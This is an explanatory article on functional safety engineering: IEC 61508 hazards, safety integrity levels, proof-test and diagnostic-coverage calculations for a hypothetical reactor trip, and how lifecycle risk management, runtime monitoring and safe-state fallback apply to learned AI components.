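# Lifecycle risk management, real-time monitoring and safe-state fallback in safety-critical systems, and their transfer to AI

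## Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Safety engineering deals with machines, plants and vehicles that can injure people or damage property and the environment. Its standards differ in wording across industries, but three requirements recur. Lifecycle risk management means that the people responsible for a system find out how it could do harm, reduce the risk, and keep it low from the first concept until the system's retirement. Real-time monitoring means that a person or a device checks the running system for departures from safe operation. Safe-state fallback means that when such a departure occurs, there is a way to bring the system into a condition where the risk is acceptable.

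General guidance on artificial intelligence now includes lifecycle risk management, real-time monitoring and safe-state fallback. These practices come from work on valves, relays and conventional software, and engineers disagree about how well they suit systems that learn from data. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the engineers' terms, which have stricter meanings than in everyday speech.

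Much of that vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The definitions are in the fourth part of its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Committees in particular industries base their own standards on IEC 61508, though medical electrical equipment follows a separate standard, IEC 60601. IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later reprinted many of the definitions and applied them to AI in a joint technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

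### A reactor and its pressure trip

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pump feeds a liquid reagent into a steel vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. A cooling jacket carries the heat away. A computer, the ordinary controller, adjusts the feed and the coolant to keep the temperature steady. If the cooling weakens or the feed runs too fast, the contents warm up, which makes them react faster, and the pressure rises. The plant has a separate device for that case, a pressure trip, made up of a pressure sensor, a small logic unit and a shut-off valve on the feed line. When the pressure reaches a set limit, the logic unit closes the valve, whatever the controller is doing.

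A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here overpressure in the vessel. *Harm* is the injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, that a burst vessel would cause. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A company that moves its control room to the far side of the site leaves the hazard unchanged but lowers the risk, because a burst would hurt fewer people.

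Engineers first estimate the risk of the equipment without any countermeasures. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a short set of notes on the standard, explains that including them would hide how much risk the countermeasures must remove. The engineers then reduce the risk, in an order of preference that the ISO/IEC report takes from IEC 61508. The first choice is a design that is safe in itself, such as one that never holds enough reagent to burst the vessel, followed by protective devices such as the trip, and then information for users, such as operating instructions. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on the protective devices working correctly.

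The risk that remains after all this is the *residual risk*. It is never zero, and the plant may run if it is tolerable. Definitions of tolerable risk vary. The one Johnson reproduces refers to the current values of society, while the one in the ISO/IEC report refers to the current state of the art. The two can give different answers, since the public may refuse a risk that the best available techniques cannot lower. Under either definition, "safe" means free of intolerable risk, so a reactor that could still burst counts as safe if a burst is unlikely enough.

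A *safety function* is an action that must work to keep a hazard from causing harm. IEC 61508 ties each one to a specific hazardous event and a particular piece of equipment. A safety function for the reactor might be to close the feed valve when the pressure reaches the limit, fast enough to prevent a burst. The sensor, logic unit and valve carry out this function together, so it fails if any of them fails. Engineers use safety integrity levels, which the next section explains, to grade how reliably a safety function must work.

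The safety function exists to reach or hold a *safe state*. A glossary by the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes the definition in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, as "State of the process when safety is achieved". This is nearly circular, so someone who knows the plant has to work out what the safe state is. For the reactor, it is feed shut and cooling on. Switching everything off would be unsafe because reagent already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed valve closes. A safe state is any condition in which the risk is acceptable, whether the system has stopped or is still running. An airliner at cruising height, for example, has no stopped safe state until it lands.

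The same reactor needs both fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A *fail-safe* design responds to a fault by stopping safely. For example, a spring pushes the feed valve shut and compressed air holds it open, so the valve closes if air, power or signal is lost. The coolant pump has to be *fail-operational* because losing cooling is dangerous. Cooling must continue after a fault, for example through a second pump with its own power supply. The IEC standard does not explicitly use the concept of fail-safe, but it accepts designs based on that principle if they meet the relevant clauses. The fail-safe label does not guarantee safety, since a valve that closes on loss of air can still jam open with dirt in its seat.

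A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the normal controller can no longer be trusted. In the reactor it is the trip, but it could also be a simpler controller that holds the feed at a low fixed rate, or an operator who closes a valve by hand. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or behaviour while it operates. The trip contains one, which consists of the sensor and the comparison of its reading with the limit. An engineer could add another that checks the controller's commands and rejects any feed rate outside a permitted range. This second monitor would act before the pressure changed. However, someone would have to work out beforehand which commands are dangerous, which is harder than knowing what pressure the steel can withstand.

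### Random and systematic faults

The trip can fail because a part breaks, such as when a sensor membrane corrodes or a relay wears out. These failures are called *random hardware faults*. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of identical relays is steady enough to measure. Engineers can use measured rates to calculate how often the whole trip is likely to fail. They can also fit a second valve behind the first, which helps as long as the same cause does not disable both.

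The trip can also fail when none of its parts is broken. The specification may give the limit in the wrong unit, or the program may contain a comparison that goes wrong at very high readings. IEC calls this a systematic failure, one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. The underlying defect, a *systematic fault*, is present in every copy from the first day but has no effect until the right conditions arise. A second trip running the same program will fail at the same moment as the first, so duplication does not protect against the fault. Software does not corrode or wear out, so its own faults are all systematic.

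Before programmable devices, safety functions ran entirely in hardware, and functional safety dealt mainly with random faults. The ISO/IEC report describes how attention moved to systematic failures as software took over more of these functions. However, IEC states in the introduction to its definitions that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Under the standard, developers who have met all its requirements may instead claim that a safety function achieves its reliability target, even though no one has measured the software's contribution. Those requirements are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice.

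A reliability claim for a computerised trip therefore combines a calculation from hardware failure rates with an argument that certain development methods have produced good enough software in the past. The software argument depends on that track record. The ISO/IEC report finds a robust body of knowledge on how to avoid systematic failures in conventional software, but only limited information on how to specify, design and verify a functionally safe AI system.

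### Learned components

In conventional software, the main logic of the trip is a single line of code that compares the measured pressure with the limit. A reviewer can read the line, trace it to a written requirement and test it just below and just above that limit.

Suppose the plant's owner wants an earlier warning than pressure can give. Engineers collect several years of records of temperature, flow and stirrer load, and label each stretch by whether a pressure surge followed. They then train a neural network, essentially a large formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program changes the numbers in small steps to make the outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The engineers choose the data, the form of the network and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule that separates a dangerous hour from a safe one. The network is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour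 comes from training on data.

The most immediate consequence is that a reviewer can neither read the network line by line nor check it against a complete specification. The ISO/IEC report lists the missing specification and limited test coverage among the obstacles to verification. It treats some AI as less opaque than others. A model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output, as a heat balance does in the reactor. The difficulty arises where no such scientific model exists, and developers often turn to machine learning in those cases.

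The network also depends on what the records contain. According to the ISO/IEC report, a model is wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and adding more ordinary observations can move it further from conditions that are rare but real. This is a particular problem for safety work because a well-run plant produces very few near-bursts, so its records have the least data on the events the network is meant to catch.

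The network may give a wrong output with high confidence. Such networks usually output a score that operators read as a probability. Training fits the score to the examples in the records, and nothing in ordinary training forces it towards "uncertain" when an input resembles none of them. A wrong score can look just like a right one, so it can be harder to detect than a failed pressure sensor, which often gives a physically impossible reading.

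Learned components are also exposed to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data they receive in use and the data they were trained on. For example, the plant might switch to another supplier's catalyst, or a technician might replace a thermometer with one that reads slightly higher. The network's accuracy can then fall even though no part has broken and the network has not changed, and it may raise no alarm. The conventional trip is much less exposed to this because the vessel's strength does not depend on the catalyst's supplier. But it is not immune, because the old pressure limit is too high if the steel has corroded.

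Errors of this sort fit the definition of a systematic failure because, as long as the network's parameters stay fixed, the same input normally gives the same wrong output in every copy. The usual remedies are less suitable, however. A programmer can fix a bad comparison by correcting one line, but an engineer who finds a bad output has to retrain the network. Retraining can also change the outputs for other inputs, so the engineer can no longer rely on the earlier test results. According to the ISO/IEC report, if the network keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts steadily away from what the developers tested.

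Engineers can estimate a learned component's failure rate, as they would a relay's, by running it on a large set of test cases and counting the mistakes. Conventional software seldom allows such a direct measurement. But the rate describes only the mix of situations in the test set. A relay's failure rate also assumes certain operating conditions, such as a temperature range, but the manufacturer can list those on a data sheet, whereas nobody knows in full which conditions matter for the learned component.

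According to the ISO/IEC report, mature functional safety standards did not yet cover AI in 2024, and some explicitly forbade its use. That is changing slowly. A draft third edition of the definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces definitions for AI as a class of software technology. The draft went to national committees for a vote in February 2025.

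### The requirements in AI guidance

AI guidance has borrowed from safety engineering. A clear, short example is the section headed "Safe" in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023. It applies to AI systems of any kind and, unlike the European Union's AI Act, is voluntary. The "Safe" section is only a few paragraphs long but contains all three requirements. It says developers should consider safety throughout the lifecycle, beginning as early as possible in planning and design. The practical approaches it lists include simulation, testing in the domain of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended or expected functioning, or to have a human intervene. It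 also advises AI developers to take cues from safety work in fields such as transportation and healthcare.

A reactor engineer would recognise every item in the section but would find that important details are missing. The section sets no reliability target for the monitor and no time within which the shutdown must take effect. Its definition of safety comes from another ISO/IEC document, under which a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The section does not define the safe state that a system should reach instead. For the reactor, that definition determined whether a shutdown cut all power or left the coolant on. But the framework covers everything from film recommendations to surgical robots, so no single reliability target or time limit could suit them all, and it refers readers to the guidelines and standards of their own sectors.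 In the same chapter, NIST warns that systems which generalise poorly beyond their training data increase risk, and adds that people may have to step in where an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

NIST is revising the framework but had not published version 2.0 by the autumn of 2026. A notice above the online text of NIST (2023) mentions one source of the revision: in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The safety section contains no such references, so the instruction gives no reason to expect changes there. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework when staff last modified the page on 30 September 2026. The page's title follows an executive order of the previous day, under which NIST is adopting "super intelligence" in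 its communications.

Newer documents come closer to reactor safety practice. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile of the framework for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The needs the profile will address include fail-safe operation, graceful degradation (a loss of performance that is gradual and visible rather than sudden) and deterministic behaviour. Examples in the note include robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant-monitoring systems whose operators watch for changes that take the environment outside "verified regions of validity", which is in effect a check for distribution shift. Under separate government guidance, which the trade outlet Utility Dive reported on, infrastructure operators should have failsafe mechanisms that let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations.

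How much of this is achievable depends on where the AI sits. If a neural network controls the feed and a conventional trip protects the vessel, the trip works whether or not anyone understands the network, provided that pressure reveals the danger in time. If the network is the trip, the safety function itself becomes hard to verify, for the same reasons that other learned components are. A general-purpose model, released without one fixed use, raises a more basic difficulty. IEC 61508 defines a safety function by the equipment it protects and the hazardous event it prevents, and nobody has drawn up a complete list of either for a model that both writes software and answers medical questions. The dispute is over how far requirements written for conventional machinery and software fit AI in each of these positions, and what would have to replace them where they do not.

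## How the standards control risk across a system's life

IEC 61508 divides a safety system's life into 16 phases, from the first idea for a plant to its dismantling. For each phase, IEC lists an objective, the information engineers need before they start and the documents they have to produce. The sequence has changed little since the first edition, whose text dates from 1997. The second edition, from 2010, is in force. A vote on the third closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed it as in development afterwards. Changes in the third edition include more detailed requirements on the competence and independence of the people who do safety work, and a statement of how the standard applies to AI.

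### From the first idea to a specification

The first five phases produce a specification. For the reactor with the pressure trip, engineers begin by studying the equipment and its surroundings, including neighbouring plants that could interact with it. They then decide what the analysis will cover, for example whether it includes the pipes that bring in the reagent.

Hazard and risk analysis comes third. The engineers list the hazardous events that could happen in any reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and rare operating modes such as a restart after a long shutdown. They trace the sequence of events that leads to each one, and estimate how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. If a later decision undermines the analysis, they have to do it again. The IEC gives the example of a valve that engineers expect to fail open or closed. When they examine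 the controller's detailed design, they discover that the valve could also oscillate, which could cause an accident in a way they had not analysed.

In the fourth phase, engineers specify a safety function for each hazardous event and how much the risk must fall. The fifth phase, allocation, divides that reduction among protections, such as the trip, a mechanical relief valve and a blast wall. A company may treat these as independent, and so multiply their failure probabilities, only if they work in different ways, use different types of equipment, share no power supply or test procedure whose failure could disable them all, and stand far enough apart that one foreseeable failure does not disable the others. Otherwise, it needs a separate analysis to show that they are independent enough.

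IEC also limits how reliable a company can assume its ordinary controller is. Unless the company builds and maintains the controller as a safety system, it must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. Without this limit, an optimistic estimate of the controller's reliability would make a weak trip look sufficient.

### Building, running and changing the system

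Three planning phases come before construction. The maintenance plan, for instance, has to specify how often technicians test the trip, and when and on whose authority they may bypass it. After engineers build and install the trip, they validate it by checking it against the safety requirements in each relevant mode of operation. Validation catches a trip that differs from its specification, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong pressure limit in the specification itself, because a trip built to that limit passes.

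Operation is normally the longest phase. Staff record the time and cause of every demand on the trip, how the trip performed, and any faults found during routine maintenance. Engineers compare these records with the assumptions in the original analysis. If the pressure reaches the limit twice a year instead of the assumed once in two years, or if valves stick more often than predicted, the calculation behind the design no longer holds. The engineers then revise the risk analysis and, if necessary, ask for a modification.

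A modification needs an authorised request that gives the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers do an impact analysis before anyone approves the work. If the change affects functional safety, they return to an appropriate earlier phase and repeat every phase after it. A programmer can enter a new pressure limit in the trip's software in a few seconds, but the change could send the team back to the hazard analysis. Decommissioning, the last phase, follows the same procedure because the vessel can still burst while workers are emptying it.

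### Safety integrity levels

Allocation gives each safety function a reliability target, which falls into one of four bands called safety integrity levels. The levels have two scales, depending on how often the function has to act. The reactor trip, for example, may wait years before the pressure rises. *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes a function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. The measure for these functions is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). A function that acts more often, or all the time, is in high-demand or continuous operation. Its measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, because each failure soon exposes people to the hazard.

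| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Factor by which a low-demand function cuts the accident rate | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. No one may claim a figure below the bottom of the SIL 4 band for a single system. In the 2025 draft, IEC still considers these limits the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years, far longer than anyone can test a system before using it.

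The level also determines how strictly engineers must develop the software, but the calculations below cover random hardware faults only.

### How a test schedule decides whether a trip is safe

Suppose faults in the reactor's cooling would push the pressure towards the danger point five times a year. An alarm sounds first, and an operator corrects nine faults in ten, which leaves 0.5 demands a year on the trip. HSE treats one failure in ten as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care might achieve. Suppose also that the company can tolerate 0.001 bursts a year, or one in a thousand years.

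The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD, according to an IEC explanation that the equipment maker Omron reprints in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* The PFD can therefore be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, which lies in the SIL 2 band. This calculation assumes the trip is independent of the controller. If both rely on the same pressure sensor, a single stuck reading could make the controller overfeed the vessel and keep the trip from acting.

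The engineers now check whether their design meets 0.002. The trip has a single channel: one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. Automatic checks reveal some faults at once, such as a broken wire. Others stay hidden, such as a valve that has seized open, and nobody learns of them until the next test or the next emergency. Let these dangerous undetected faults occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and let technicians test the trip every T hours. Straight after a successful test, the probability that the trip has failed is zero. It climbs by about λ every hour and reaches about λT just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

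PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* has the same formula, with the conditions that repairs take little time compared with the test interval and that the resulting PFD is small. For the reactor it gives these results:

| Time between tests | PFD | Expected bursts per year | Within the 0.001 target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | No |
| Four months (2,920 hours) | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | Yes |
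| One month (730 hours) | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | Yes |

The longest acceptable test interval is 4,000 hours, about five and a half months. The equipment is identical in every row, so a maintenance manager can make an adequate design inadequate just by moving from four-monthly to yearly tests. The resulting PFD of 0.0044 allows more than twice the tolerable number of bursts, but it is still within SIL 2, so the problem would not be visible from the SIL label.

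HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. Otherwise an emergency is likely to reveal a hidden fault before a test does. The product is 0.5 with yearly tests, which is uncomfortably high, and 0.17 with four-monthly tests. The simple formula is also less accurate at 0.5, where it overestimates the burst rate. A fuller calculation, which counts only the first demand after each hidden fault, gives about 0.0019 bursts a year with yearly tests, still nearly double the target.

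The fault rate assumed for the trip is optimistic. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, uses rates of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a pressure transmitter and 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a valve with its actuator and solenoid. A single channel made of those parts would have about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected faults per hour. With yearly tests, its PFD would be 0.011, which is only SIL 1. Technicians would have to test it about every nine weeks to meet the reactor's target.

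Tests can also miss faults. In an example from HSE, a valve is fully tested only when its plant shuts down every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. Staff can move the valve part of the way every three months without stopping the plant. This shows whether the valve has stuck, but not whether it would close fully. Adding these partial tests cuts the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would cut it only to 0.014, because some faults can be found only in the full test.

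The 61508 Association reports a similar effect in a larger protection system with three pressure transmitters and duplicate valves. Its calculation, which allows for causes that disable both valves at once, gives a PFD of 0.0013 with yearly tests that find every fault. With more realistic tests, including valve tests that find 85% of dangerous faults, the PFD is 0.0034. The second figure would exceed the reactor's target of 0.002.

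Valves account for about four-fifths of the 0.0013, and the logic unit for less than 0.2%. The figure leaves out systematic faults in the software that runs on the logic unit, so an engineer who relied on it alone would spend the whole budget on valves and overlook those faults.

### Medicine and aviation

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which describes a repeating process and sets no numerical bands. The manufacturer identifies a device's hazards, estimates the risks, and compares them with its own criteria. It reduces the risks that are too high and checks that the new measures work and have not created further hazards. It then judges whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. After release, it collects information from production and use, such as complaints and service records. If a nurse reports that an infusion pump's keypad registers one press as two, the manufacturer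 reopens the risk analysis.

European law makes a similar loop compulsory for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires continuous risk management throughout a device's life. Its order of preference for reducing risks is close to the one in IEC 61508, and it names alarms among the protective measures. If later information changes the estimate of a risk, manufacturers must amend their control measures where necessary.

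Device makers can weigh a device's benefit to the patient against its risks, which has no equivalent in the reactor calculation. A defibrillator's shock can injure, but a patient in cardiac arrest will probably die without it. The same probability of injury would be unacceptable in a device that only measured the pulse.

Aviation regulators rely more on fixed numbers. In the United States and Europe, rule 25.1309 covers the systems of large aeroplanes. The manufacturer classifies each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. A catastrophic condition, such as a loss of control that would destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in their guidance as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. They derive this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth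 of those accidents caused by aircraft systems. Dividing that tenth among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions per aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore cannot use excellent reliability data to justify relying on a single critical valve. IEC 61508 also sets minimum fault tolerance, but at the lower safety integrity levels a single channel like the reactor trip can be enough.

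Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following two documents from SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers grade each function by how severe its failure would be, and the grade determines how rigorous the development process must be. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail, work out which combinations of faults would cause each failure, and check the finished design against the targets.

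After an aircraft is certified, operators and manufacturers report failures in service under the system of continued airworthiness, and the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition. A directive is legally binding and can order inspections, repairs or software changes on every aircraft of a type. IEC 61508 has no equivalent enforcement mechanism and relies on the plant's own staff to notice when their records of demands on the safety system no longer match the analysis.

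### What it means to minimise risk

An instruction to minimise risk, read literally, would forbid building the reactor, because not building it would eliminate the risk of it bursting. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide when a company may stop reducing risk, and their rules differ.

British employers must make workplace risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning of this standard to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. An employer therefore need not spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but clearly must spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice instead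 of making such calculations.

The reactor example shows how ALARP differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Testing every four months already meets the company's target. Monthly tests would prevent a further 0.00055 bursts a year. If a burst would do £10 million of harm, that benefit is worth about £5,500 a year. The nine extra tests would cost £9,000 a year, at £1,000 each. An ordinary comparison would reject them, but under ALARP the company would have a hard time refusing, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. HSE sets no fixed ratio, and allows a larger disproportion where the initial risk is larger.

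EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The regulation defines this as reduction "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so the limit depends on the patient's interests, and the definition does not mention cost. For example, lowering the dose from an X-ray machine reduces the radiation risk, but too low a dose makes the images too poor for a diagnosis. The risk reduction expected of manufacturers also depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission set out amendments to simplify the device rules and reduce their burden.

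The aviation target does not vary with the cost of meeting it. A manufacturer cannot use expense to justify a design that misses 10⁻⁹. Once a design meets the target and contains no critical single failure, the rule does not require further improvements, even cheap ones that ALARP would require.

### Where control systems go wrong

HSE has studied which parts of the lifecycle fail in practice. *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 accidents and near-accidents involving control systems to show that straightforward precautions could have prevented them, though it summarises 22 of them only briefly. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, and HSE left it unchanged because it considered the lessons still valid despite advances in technology. A trade report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, lists the share of incidents whose primary cause lay in each phase.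 The incident counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The sample of 34 incidents is too small for the 44% to describe control systems in general, though engineers often cite it that way. Even if HSE had drawn the incidents at random, the true share for specification could plausibly lie between 29% and 61%, and the share for changes after commissioning between 10% and 37%. These ranges overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that specification causes more incidents than later changes.

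The way HSE selected the incidents is a bigger problem, because adding more incidents chosen the same way would not correct it. HSE chose cases that readers could learn from, and readers learn more from an obvious, preventable defect than from a relay that wore out. The analysts also had to pick one primary cause for each incident. Someone who knows how an accident happened can nearly always think of something the specification should have included, which may inflate the number of incidents attributed to specification. Since the study counts only failures, it gives no failure rate for any phase.

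Serious incidents have started in every phase, including seven that followed changes to systems already in service. Those seven are a reason to take the rules on modification seriously, whatever share of all serious incidents follows such changes. The 15 incidents that began in the specification point to a limit of the reactor calculation. More frequent tests lower the PFD by finding broken parts sooner, but they do not reveal a wrong pressure limit in the specification.

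## How conventional systems are monitored and brought to a safe state

If technicians test a reactor's pressure trip every four months, a broken trip can go unnoticed for almost that long. Engineers therefore add automatic checks that run every few seconds or milliseconds, and keep the manual tests for faults the automatic checks miss.

### Finding hidden faults

The logic unit can check many of the trip's parts. For example, a working pressure transmitter typically sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so zero current means a broken wire or dead transmitter rather than low pressure. Self-tests can also detect a drifting signal or a valve in the wrong position, as Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues explain in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2009), but these tests never detect every fault.

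*Diagnostic coverage* is the fraction of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect. Suppose the trip has a total dangerous failure rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With 60% coverage, the rate of hidden failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour, as in the earlier reactor calculation, and yearly manual tests give a PFD of 0.0044. With 90% coverage, the hidden failure rate falls to 0.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the PFD to 0.0011, so the trip meets its target of 0.002 without extra manual tests.

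This improvement depends on what happens after a self-test detects a fault. Some systems shut the plant down at once, while others only raise an alarm. If the plant keeps running for a week while technicians wait for a spare part, the unprotected time adds about 0.0004 to the PFD.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to estimate coverage optimistically. IEC 61508 caps a part's safety integrity level (SIL) according to its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are harmless or detected. According to Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, increasing this fraction from 60% to 99% raises the cap for a part with no backup from no safety claim to SIL 3. Hauge and colleagues report that predicted failure rates are often no more than a tenth of the rates seen in operation, and give overestimated coverage as one possible cause.

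A crashed processor cannot run self-tests, so systems also use a *watchdog timer*, a circuit that counts down and resets the processor if the count reaches zero. Working software restarts the count at regular intervals. The watchdog needs its own clock, preferably on a separate chip, because a processor fault could disable a built-in one.

Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* compares how much different watchdogs can detect. A simple watchdog resets the processor only if the software's signal is late, so software that runs just five of its ten routines in each cycle can still signal in time. A windowed watchdog also resets the processor if the signal comes too early, which may mean the program has skipped a step. In a more thorough design, each routine leaves a marker when it runs, and the software sends the signal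 only if the markers are in the right order. For these three designs, IEC 61508 lets designers claim at most low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%) diagnostic coverage, respectively.

A badly connected watchdog may detect very little. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, a timer interrupt alone restarted the watchdog in a Toyota electronic throttle, and that interrupt could continue after the tasks controlling the throttle had stopped. A single task also handled all five of the throttle's fail-safe modes, including engine shutdown. EDN based its account on testimony from an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a 2013 lawsuit. An earlier NASA investigation had found no electronic cause for the unintended acceleration in dispute.

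Engineers must also decide what the outputs do during a reset. Some output chips drop their current to zero when the processor stops communicating. In the reactor, the feed valve should close at zero current, but the coolant pump must keep running.

Another check is to compare redundant channels. Two pressure sensors on the same vessel should give nearly the same reading. A large difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The logic unit can use self-tests to find the faulty sensor or, if there are three sensors, treat the one that disagrees with the other two as faulty. In a two-channel arrangement called 1oo2D, which IEC (2025) includes in its draft guidance, the system follows the healthy channel if self-tests find a fault in the other, and goes to the safe state if the self-tests do not identify the faulty channel. Comparison does not reveal a fault that affects both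 readings equally, such as solids blocking a pipe that both sensors share.

The remaining faults are left to the manual *proof tests*. The simple PFD formula assumes that these tests find everything, which exida's *How to calculate proof test coverage* calls unrealistic. *Safety*, a 2025 article on the trade site Automation.com, gives a formula with two terms. If proof tests find a fraction C of the hidden faults, and the system stays in service for L hours, then:

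PFD ≈ CλT ÷ 2 + (1 − C)λL ÷ 2

If tests every four months find 90% of the reactor trip's hidden faults, and the trip stays in service for 20 years, the first term is 0.0013 and the second is 0.0088. The PFD is then about 0.010, five times the target. Testing more often reduces only the first term. The company can reduce the second only by improving the tests, or by replacing or fully overhauling the trip sooner.

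Tests miss faults partly because test conditions differ from emergency conditions. A valve may close during a test but lack the force to close against full process pressure. Technicians can also disable a trip by leaving a sensor's isolation valve shut or a bypass switched on after a test.

### The time available

Even a fault-free trip is useless if it acts too late. *Process Safety Time*, from the industry body EEMUA, defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Detection and reaction together must take less time than this.

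Suppose the reactor's cooling fails and, without a trip, the vessel would burst 120 seconds later. The pressure takes 70 seconds to reach the trip limit, which leaves 50 seconds for the trip to work. The sensor and logic unit take 3 seconds, and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The pressure then keeps rising for another 20 seconds as the remaining reagent reacts. The total is 38 seconds, which leaves a margin of 12. If corrosion slows the valve to 30 seconds, the total becomes 53 seconds and the vessel bursts, even though the valve closed fully 17 seconds earlier.

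Slow valves are common. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, examined failures at six oil and gas installations. In 153 of the 266 dangerous hidden failures of shutdown valves, the valve moved too slowly, and in another 100 it did not move as required. A proof test that recorded only whether a valve eventually closed would have missed most of these failures.

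The same rule applies to self-tests. In the worst case, a fault appears just after one test and goes undetected until the next, so the interval between tests counts toward the detection time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar limit called the *fault-tolerant time interval*. Suppose a fault in a car's electric steering becomes dangerous after 100 milliseconds. With a self-test every 50 milliseconds and 30 milliseconds to switch off the motor, the response takes at most 80 milliseconds. If the self-test runs only every 80 milliseconds, the response can take 110 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit.

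Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that this calculation applies to single-channel systems, since a second channel can still act while the first has an undetected fault. It also explains that engineers must add up the longest possible delays. Under IEC's rules for safety networks, they can use measured delays only to check that the sum is plausible.

### Two channels with a shared cause

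Suppose the plant installs a second complete trip, with its own sensor, logic unit and valve, and either trip can stop the feed. Each has a hidden fault rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested yearly, so each has a PFD of 0.0044. If their failures are independent, the probability that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)². The average over a test interval of T hours is (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two average PFDs would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because the probability of failure peaks at the same time for both trips, just before their tests.

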